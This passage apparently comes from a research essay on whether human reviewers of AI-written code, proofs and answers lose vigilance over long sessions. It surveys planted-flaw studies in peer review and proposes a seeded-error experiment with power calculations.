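To justify a time limit, we need evidence of how many defects people find in each part of a review. *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) includes a graph in which reviewers found another defect every ten minutes, on average, until about the 60-minute mark, when the rate suddenly dropped. RhodeCode's *Code Review*, the documentation of another review tool, makes the stronger claim that nobody finds a defect after 90 minutes.

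Oram and Wilson cite work published by Alastair Dunsmore in 2000, apparently *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood. That paper is mainly about why reviewers struggle with defects they can recognise only by combining information from different parts of a program, rather than about tiredness. In *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, the same researchers describe three experiments in which third-year computer science students inspected Java code at about 100 lines an hour, in sessions of one and a half to two hours.

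If the graph comes from sessions like these, it is limited by their length, since nobody can find a defect after a 90-minute session ends. The sudden drop at around an hour might also occur because students have finished reading the code. A student who reads it once at a steady pace will find defects at a steady rate, then almost none after reaching the end. People who finish early also pull down the average for the remaining time.

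Even students who kept rereading would find fewer defects as the easy ones ran out. Suppose a student is able to find eight defects in the code, and finds half of the remaining ones every half hour. The student finds four in the first half hour, two in the second and one in the third, with no loss of skill or attention. This decline is gradual, so it fits the reported graph less well than the explanation that students reached the end of the code. But it would affect any experiment in which people keep looking at the same material.

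The graph is therefore weak evidence for a vigilance decrement, though it doesn't rule one out. It also comes from students reviewing code written by people. The experiments with AI agents described earlier didn't measure detection by the minute either. Anthropic counted how many requests a tester had already answered, and *Looks Fine to Me* compared two rounds of tasks. To isolate the effect of time, an experiment would have to give reviewers equally difficult errors early and late in a session.

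Many reviews in experiments are too short for this. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 developers and students as they looked for three seeded defects in a change of about 100 lines. Participants first added three features to the same program, so they did not start the review fresh. The review took only about 14 minutes on average. Participants took five or six minutes to report a first defect, and those who reported a second took roughly four to six more.

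di Biase and colleagues set no time limit, and the code stayed available for as long as anyone wanted to read it. Even so, the group found only 37 of a possible 84 defects, and just one of the 28 people found the third.

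## Conceptual errors missed from the start

Participants in di Biase and colleagues' study missed more than half of the seeded defects in short reviews, which a decline in vigilance during the session can hardly explain. If even fresh reviewers miss most conceptual errors, preventing a decline would help them catch only a small share of the errors they now miss. Medical journals have sent reviewers papers with planted flaws to measure how many they miss.

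### Papers with planted flaws

In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that had been accepted for publication and wrote eight weaknesses into it. They sent it to 420 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, and 221 replied. On average, the reviewers who replied commented on two of the eight. Nobody spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study, which also made no apparent difference.

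*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) repeated the test with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent. Training some of them between papers helped only slightly. They most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how patients were assigned to treatments that can make a useless treatment look effective.

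Subtler errors are harder to find. In a trial at an orthopaedic journal, reviewers found on average fewer than one of the five planted errors. One of the researchers told Retraction Watch that the team had made the errors subtle so that the paper would still seem good overall (*Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, 2016). Such a paper is closer to AI output, which often looks competent even where it is wrong.

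None of these studies controlled how rested the reviewers were, and some may have read the paper after a day at the hospital. But the reviewers each read a single paper and chose when and how fast to read it, which is very different from a long watch, so a vigilance decrement is unlikely to be the main reason for such low scores.

Reviewers may also have noticed some flaws without reporting them. Smith wrote in *Peer review* (2006) that most reviewers in the BMJ's experiments spotted only about a quarter of the errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford who had unknowingly taken part in one experiment, objected in a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education. She had judged the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to provide a fuller list, but the journal never asked for it. She was sure that many others would have done the same. Smith, who had edited the BMJ at the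 time, replied that she had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, it was wrong.

Schroter and colleagues' results suggest that Greenhalgh's explanation covers only part of the problem. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop after finding a few fatal flaws, yet they reported fewer errors than reviewers who did. Fewer than 40 percent of them mentioned the biased randomization, compared with more than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection. Some may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, but that would mean they misjudged a major error.

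People also miss errors that take no special knowledge to recognise. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) used a published report with 39 discrepancies, or pairs of statements or results that could not both be true. For example, the report gave a figure of 18.1 percent for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5 percent. The researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. Sixty-two percent found none. On average, participants found only 4.7 percent of the discrepancies, although one person found 26 of the 39.

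Readers could take as long as they liked, and those who recorded their time typically spent 20 minutes. Afterwards, only 30 percent reported looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Many said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions. A careful reader who knows enough to recognise an error can therefore still miss it if they never make the comparison that would reveal it.

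### Disagreements over short proofs

Judging a proof can involve more than checking each line by formal rules, even though a proof is supposed to be either valid or not. In 2008 Keith Weber observed eight mathematicians as they judged purported proofs. They sometimes wrote a small proof of their own to justify a step, and sometimes tried the claim on examples.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students reading short proofs in 2012. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than the students, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason for each step. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

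A year later, Inglis, Alcock, Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Most of those who accepted the argument did not change their minds after hearing an objection that others had raised.

Tiredness is a poor explanation for disagreement over such short texts. Many people who accepted the calculus argument still thought it good enough after being shown the gap, so not everyone had simply overlooked it. They may have applied a different standard for how much a proof can leave unsaid. The disagreements therefore do not give a miss rate that can be compared with the BMJ's. Similarly, a reviewer who says nothing about a step in an AI-written proof may have seen the gap and thought it harmless.

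### AI answers that are usually right

People who review AI output often know that it is probably correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recreated this situation with 106 freelance workers, who each judged answers to 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own view, then saw an answer from the AI model GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI help. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

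GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75 percent. Participants averaged 74 percent without the research suggestions and 73 percent with them. They rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones.

Participants were more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart a little. But several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as confirmation.

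The better a search is at exposing errors, the more reassuring it should be when it finds none. Suppose an answer has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. If a search that exposes 95 percent of wrong answers finds nothing, that chance falls to less than 2 percent. If the search exposes 30 percent of wrong answers, the chance falls only to about 19 percent. A reviewer who doesn't know how good their search was can easily become too confident.

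These participants were not experts in most of the subjects, so the results are more relevant to reviewers who lack expertise than to a programmer checking familiar code. Recchia and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned an AI model before they answered. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Reading both arguments might help reviewers who would otherwise look only for support for the AI's answer.

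Even short AI answers can mislead professionals. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people in professional jobs to judge AI answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test. The answers were 42 to 150 words long. Seven had an error planted in the final conclusion, with the reasoning before it left intact. The table shows the estimated share of wrong and right answers that participants rejected.

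| Length of the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

In signal detection terms, these are hit rates and false alarm rates. For short answers, participants did no better than if they had rejected answers at random. Rarity cannot explain these misses, because almost half the answers were wrong. The advantage of medium-length answers is less certain, because there were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, and one unusually easy question could have produced much of the difference.

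### Experts comparing research proposals

A plan or research proposal can be harder to judge than an answer because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

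Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent when counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Neither discussion nor strong confidence alone raised agreement clearly above chance.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers independently choose it with the same probability p, they agree with probability

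p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53 percent then means that each researcher is right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 68 percent means 80 percent of the time. The true figures could be lower if researchers share mistaken preferences, or higher if many pairs were too close for either choice to be wrong.

The final set of 92 pairs had an estimated agreement of 77 percent, but Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This makes sense for testing AI models, because marking their answers requires a clear correct answer, but an engineer choosing between two plans cannot discard the difficult comparisons.

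Transcripts of the discussions show that some researchers disagreed because they had misread a proposal, a mistake that a more careful reading could correct. Others understood the proposal but disagreed about whether a technique would work. A rest might prevent some of the misreadings, but it would not settle the disagreements about whether a technique would work.

### Reading, understanding and reporting

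A simple model separates these causes. To catch an error, a reviewer has to read the relevant part attentively, understand enough to recognise the fault, and then report it:

D = A × U × R.

D is the chance of catching the error, and A is the chance of reading attentively. U is the chance that an attentive reader recognises the error, and R is the chance that a reader who recognises the error reports it. U depends partly on whether the reader thinks to make the right comparison, and many of Cole's readers did not.

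The numbers in the next table are invented. Assuming that reviewers report everything they recognise, R is 1. U is 0.95 for easy errors and 0.30 for hard ones.

| Error | Reviewer | A | U | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fresh | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Easy | Less attentive | 0.80 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Hard | Fresh | 0.95 | 0.30 | 29% |
| Hard | Less attentive | 0.80 | 0.30 | 24% |
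| Hard | Less attentive, and understands less | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16% |

The same loss of attention lowers detection by 14 percentage points for easy errors but by less than 5 for hard ones. Out of 100 hard errors, the less attentive reviewer misses 76, while a fresh reviewer would miss 71 or 72. Perfect attention would raise detection of hard errors only to 30 percent, whereas doubling U to 0.60 would raise it to 48 percent, even if attention stayed at 0.80.

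A small drop in detection can still be serious. If each hard error does ten times as much harm as an easy one, a 4.5-point drop in detecting hard errors does about three times as much harm as a 14-point drop in detecting easy ones. The proportional loss is the same for both, since the fall from 0.95 to 0.80 removes 16 percent of detections in each case.

The model may also underestimate how much the detection of hard errors suffers, because it assumes that the reviewer needs to read only one part attentively. A conceptual error may depend on three distant passages, such as a definition, an assumption and the step that uses them. If attention to each passage is independent and the reviewer doesn't go back, the chance of reading all three attentively is A³. This chance falls from 0.86 to 0.51, which lowers detection of the hard error from 26 to 15 percent. Rereading would reduce this loss when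 the reviewer knows that a step depends on an earlier assumption, but a reviewer who missed the assumption may not know to look for it.

Vigilance research has mainly measured A, through lapses of attention, and R, through changes in the criterion. It provides little evidence about U for conceptual errors, because people keeping watch know in advance what a signal looks like. Results from long exams suggest that the last row of the table may be too pessimistic for an expert.

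The planted-flaw studies measured only D. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found about 29 percent of the errors in the first paper, the same share as the fresh reviewer in the table. But many other combinations fit that figure, such as an A of 0.6, a U of 0.6 and an R of 0.8, and breaks might then help much more than they would for the reviewer in the table. Asking reviewers afterwards about passages they didn't mention could help distinguish the possibilities, since some would say they had noticed the fault and others that they had skipped the page.

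General training seems to do little for any of the three factors. A Cochrane review of ten studies found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Asking reviewers specific questions may help more. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool that guides reviewers through a checklist for reports of clinical trials. Early-career researchers who used it caught 84 percent of the inadequately reported items, compared with 19 percent in the journals' usual reviews. They also objected to 37 percent of the adequately reported items, compared with 20 percent in the usual reviews.

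Ordinary reviewers were thus no more likely to object to an inadequate item than to an adequate one. Part of the tool's advantage probably comes from R, because they choose what to mention, while reviewers using a checklist must give a verdict. Incomplete reporting is also easier to describe in advance than a wrong assumption. A checklist for code reviewers could include whether every function checks permissions, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has thought of.

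### When a computer has checked the steps

For some mathematics, reviewers no longer have to look for faulty steps. In 2026, AI systems can accompany a proof with a formal version that can be processed by a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. The checker tests the last line as strictly as the first. It rejects a proof that exchanges a limit and an integral without justification, however plausible the line looks. It also applies one standard of validity, so mathematicians no longer need to agree on how large a gap is acceptable.

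But a formal proof establishes only its formal statement, and a person still has to check that this statement is the one intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a formal version defines a prime as a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself. This definition wrongly includes 1, though it sounds right. 7 + 1 would then count as a way to make 8, so the formal statement would be weaker than the real conjecture. Lean could verify every step of a proof of this statement, and Goldbach's conjecture would still be unproved.

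Some mismatches come from the conventions of the formal language. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. An agent might prove that a payment program never lets a balance fall below zero, but represent balances as natural numbers. The theorem is true whatever the program does, because a natural number cannot be negative. Someone could pay 5 from a balance of 3, and the formal balance would be 0. A theorem can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other. For example, anything can be proved about a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3.

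For a reviewer, this can replace 50 pages of argument with one page of statements and definitions. A shorter text leaves less time for attention to lapse, and the reviewer can read it several times. In the model, A might rise to 0.99, but if the mismatch is hard to recognise and U is still 0.30, the reviewer will catch it only about 30 percent of the time. These numbers are also invented, and the peer review experiments do not show how often people miss a wrong formal statement. Another risk is that a successful check of the steps makes people trust the statement too, much as Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident when they found nothing wrong.

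The material to review in a large project does not always fit on a single page. A statement about an advanced object may depend on dozens of definitions, each built on others, and a reviewer again needs a long session to inspect them all. The definitions that an agent wrote for the project need the most attention. Those from an established library need less because other people have already used and tested them.

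Reviewers can also make some hard errors easier to find by asking for small tests of the statement. In the Goldbach example, they could ask whether the definition counts 1 as a prime. For the payment program, they could ask for a proof that it refuses to pay 5 from a balance of 3. They could also ask for an example that satisfies all the conditions of a theorem, to show that the conditions don't contradict each other. The proof checker can verify the answers, but the reviewer has to understand the subject well enough to choose tests that would reveal an error.

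## An experiment that could measure the decline

None of the studies described so far gave expert reviewers equally hard conceptual errors early and late in a long session. Some registered trials come close. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) is a registered trial in which managers in human resources and finance review five drafts with planted errors. It tests whether the number of errors they catch depends on whether they believe a person, an AI tool or an "AI employee" wrote the drafts. Each draft appears equally often in each position, and the analysis should include about 790 managers, so the data could also show whether detection falls between the first draft and the fifth. But reviewing five job descriptions or budgets is unlikely to take several hours. Another registered project, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, examines reluctance to rely on AI rather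 than fatigue.

A direct test is possible, but researchers need many errors to measure detection precisely, and reviewers of good AI output encounter very few.

### Three hours of review

Experienced programmers could review AI-written changes for two to four hours. A three-hour session would fit 36 changes at about five minutes each. Every change would come from a different program, so understanding one would not help with the next. Some changes would be sound. Others would contain a superficial error, such as a function that returns before doing its work, or a conceptual error, such as a wrong assumption about who can edit a record. Reviewers would approve or object to each change, explain any objection, and rate their confidence. The main comparison would be between the first hour and the last. Mathematicians could do the same with short proofs and engineers with plans, though many of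 these would take longer than five minutes.

The order of the changes matters because seeded errors differ greatly in difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the silent defect 8 percent of the time in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. A few easy errors in the first hour could make performance appear to decline afterward. Each change should appear equally often in each hour across reviewers, in an otherwise random order. Reviewers should also see their results only at the end, since participants in that study improved sharply after seeing theirs.

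Three further comparisons would test the conditions that might matter:

- **Rest.** Some reviewers take ten minutes away from the screen before the last hour, and others work straight through. Both groups have had the same practice, so a difference between them in the last hour would reveal a decline that learning had hidden.
- **Pace.** Some reviewers control their own speed and can look back. For others, each change disappears after that person's average reviewing time in a practice session. The two groups have similar amounts of time but different control over it.
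- **Prevalence.** Some reviewers meet errors often and others rarely.

### Scoring the verdicts

An objection counts as a hit only if it identifies the seeded error. A reviewer who rejects a faulty change because of its variable names has still missed the error. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because AI-written code can contain errors that nobody planted. Experts should therefore check whether each objection was justified, without knowing when in the session it was made.

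The usual sensitivity measure, d′, assumes that the bell curves for signals and non-signals are equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, point to evidence that another measure suits inspection tasks better:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F)).

H and F are again the hit and false alarm rates, and s is the width of the non-signal curve divided by the width of the signal curve. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. For baggage inspection, s seems to be about 0.6.

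The choice between d′ and d_a can reverse a conclusion. Suppose s is 0.6 and a reviewer starts with 80 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms. If the reviewer only becomes more cautious, and false alarms fall to 2 percent, hits should fall to 72.4 percent. d_a stays at 2.22, but d′ rises from 2.49 to 2.65, wrongly suggesting that the reviewer has become better at spotting errors. Confidence ratings would allow researchers to estimate s for code review instead of using the figure from airports.

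The analysis should also estimate lapses separately. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that lapses and a changed criterion accounted for most of the decrement in a laboratory task. Superficial errors that reviewers miss would help to reveal lapses.

To find out why reviewers missed the conceptual errors, researchers could show them the same changes on another day and tell them that each contains a fault. Errors that a reviewer still can't find are probably beyond that person's understanding, so more rest would not have helped. Errors the reviewer does find are harder to interpret, because knowing that a fault exists makes people search differently.

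The review tool should record which parts of each change were on the screen and for how long. This would distinguish files that reviewers skipped from files they read without noticing the error. Keystrokes are a poor substitute for reading time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent about 62 percent of their time without typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43 percent when they missed it. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

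### How many reviewers?

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of seeded errors in the first hour and 50 percent in the last. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this fall at the 5 percent significance level, the number of errors needed in each hour is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The formula gives about 385, and a more exact version gives 388. With eight seeded errors in each hour, that is about 50 reviewers.

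This calculation treats every error as a separate trial, although each reviewer contributes 16. This does little harm if some reviewers are better than others throughout, because the study compares each person's last hour with their own first hour. But people may differ in how much they decline. If the true declines average 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 15 points, the study needs about 66 reviewers. Giving each reviewer more errors to find would not remove this source of uncertainty.

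Detecting a smaller effect requires a much larger study. In the last section's invented example of hard errors, lower attention reduced the share of errors caught from 29 to 24 percent. Detecting that fall would take about 1,220 conceptual errors in each hour, counted across all reviewers. If each reviewer sees eight errors an hour and half are conceptual, the study needs about 305 reviewers.

Comparing groups also takes more people. To show that rest removes a 10-point decline, researchers must compare two declines, which takes roughly 200 reviewers, about four times as many as measuring one. If rest removes only half the decline, they need about 800. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues needed 695 participants for the two experiments on baggage images in *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*. Recruiting that many experienced programmers for three hours would be very expensive,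 so a first study should probably test only rest and leave pace and prevalence for later.

### Keeping the errors rare

Fifty reviewers are enough only because errors are common. Eight of every twelve changes contain an error, so reviewers would soon realise that most of the work is faulty. The table shows what happens when errors are rarer. It assumes three-hour sessions with twelve changes an hour, and ignores differences between reviewers.

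| Seeded errors | Share of changes with an error | Sessions needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight an hour | 67% | 49 | 147 |
| One an hour | 8% | 390 | 1,170 |
| One a session, in either the first or last hour | 3% | 780 | 2,340 |
| One in every 100 changes | 1% | 3,250 | 9,750 |

In the third row, 390 sessions have an early error and 390 have a late one. Fifty reviewers could share these, but each would complete about 16 sessions, and their habits might change over that time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a rise in approvals like the one described earlier, but only for agents' code. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Researchers could randomly order each reviewer's sessions so that any change over the weeks would affect those with early and late errors about equally. They could also measure that change separately.

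Another option is to give reviewers almost error-free work for two hours and then add a short burst of errors. A second group would get the same burst at the start. This design requires far fewer sessions, but the burst itself may make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 percent of ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those displays, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

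Later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets of the same kind. Planted errors could therefore change what they are supposed to measure. If most of them involve counting from zero instead of one, reviewers may get better at noticing that mistake while still missing wrong assumptions. Researchers should vary the planted errors and separately analyse the first one each reviewer encounters.

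### Predicting a reviewer's decline from a watch

On another day, the same reviewers would do a conventional vigilance task. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend the one described earlier, in which observers report images that stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Detection falls within about three minutes, so researchers can repeat the measurement several times in one visit. But a decline over three minutes may have a different cause from one over three hours, so the reviewers should also do one long, uninterrupted run.

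With 50 reviewers, the experiment could show whether the group declines on both tasks, but it would be unlikely to show whether a short test can predict who declines most and so needs more breaks from reviewing. Eight errors an hour give a very poor estimate of one person's decline. Chance alone would spread the individual results with a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with 15 points for the true differences assumed above. Even if the watch predicted true declines perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.52. If the true correlation is 0.5, researchers would observe about 0.26 and need around 115 reviewers to detect it.

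### Seeding errors in real work

Companies already pay people to review AI output, so planting errors in the reviewers' normal queues would avoid most of the experiment's cost. Airports have done something similar for years. Their threat image projection systems add pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, then notify the security officer that the item was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88 percent of these items. Each threat image appeared about 376 times in a year on average, which is nearly as many trials as one period of the proposed experiment needs.

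Airports can collect so many trials because officers inspect many bags. Medicine is a closer comparison for expert review. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so radiologists were generally able to see those seven.

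Evans and colleagues could not control which radiologist read which case. They inserted the cases slowly to keep cancer rare, but prevalence still rose from about 0.3 to 1 percent. At their rate, collecting 780 seeded errors would take almost 12 years. A large software company could do it in about eight weeks if 200 reviewers each received one seeded error every two weeks. For someone who reviews for eight hours a week at the pace assumed here, this would raise the share of changes with errors by only about half a percentage point.

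Time on task is also hard to study in real work because people can stop. Tired reviewers may go home before the late error appears, leaving mostly alert reviewers in the late group. At the start of each session, the review tool should randomly assign the error to appear after either ten minutes or two hours, and it should record how many people stop before reaching it. Finding out how those people would have done would still require a laboratory session of fixed length.

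Airport studies have produced different results in simulated and real work. European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes as a precaution. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports that professional officers' performance did not decline during an hour-long simulated task, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress. A field study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, used projected threats at real checkpoints. When workload was high, the hit rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes and then declined faster. Workload could explain the difference as much as the setting, which is a reason to record how many changes are waiting in a reviewer's queue.

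Seeded errors also have to look real. Officers judged that 34 percent of the airport images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Programmers might recognise a planted error by its style. Before using an error, researchers could mix it with natural ones and check whether other experts can pick it out.

The ethical limits are stricter for a live system than for a laboratory. Evans and colleagues obtained consent from all the radiologists beforehand, used fictitious patient details and kept the test cases out of official diagnoses. A company would also need its reviewers' consent, and its software would have to block a seeded change from release even if a reviewer approved it. The company should also reveal the error before another programmer builds on the faulty code. In tests of an agent's permission requests, a harmless imitation can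 replace the dangerous command.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output and using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may start working to improve their scores. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each missed error has an incentive to object to everything. During an experiment, managers should therefore see only group results. Missed errors should not trigger breaks either, because the worst performers would get the most rest, which could hide the decline.

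### Reading the results

The watch is needed partly as a check on the experiment. If the reviewers don't decline even on a task where most people do, their steady performance in review is weak evidence about whether the decrement transfers to reviewing AI output.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| At their own pace and with rare errors, reviewers catch fewer conceptual errors in the last hour; rest prevents this; the same people also decline on the watch | Full transfer |
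| Detection falls only at a fixed pace, or only for superficial errors | Partial transfer, limited to those conditions |
| The hit rate holds, but reviewers need more time for each change and rest restores their speed | Partial transfer, as a loss of speed |
| Detection and speed hold in review, while the same people decline on the watch | No transfer under the conditions tested |
| Performance holds on both tasks | No conclusion |
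| Detection falls in review, but rest makes no difference | Probably another cause, such as a changed expectation of how common errors are |

Full transfer does not require declines of the same size on both tasks, since the argument predicts only that performance will decline on both. The evidence for transfer would be stronger if the people who declined most on the watch also declined most in review. If rest helped, that would not show which theory of vigilance is right, because several theories predict it.

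Showing that the vigilance decline does not transfer to AI review takes more data than detecting a large decline. With 390 errors in each hour and identical hit rates, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 7. Researchers should decide in advance the largest decline that would be too small to matter. Ruling out a fall of 5 points would take about 1,190 errors in each hour.

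Researchers should also report the hit rate in the first hour, which shows how many errors reviewers miss when fresh.
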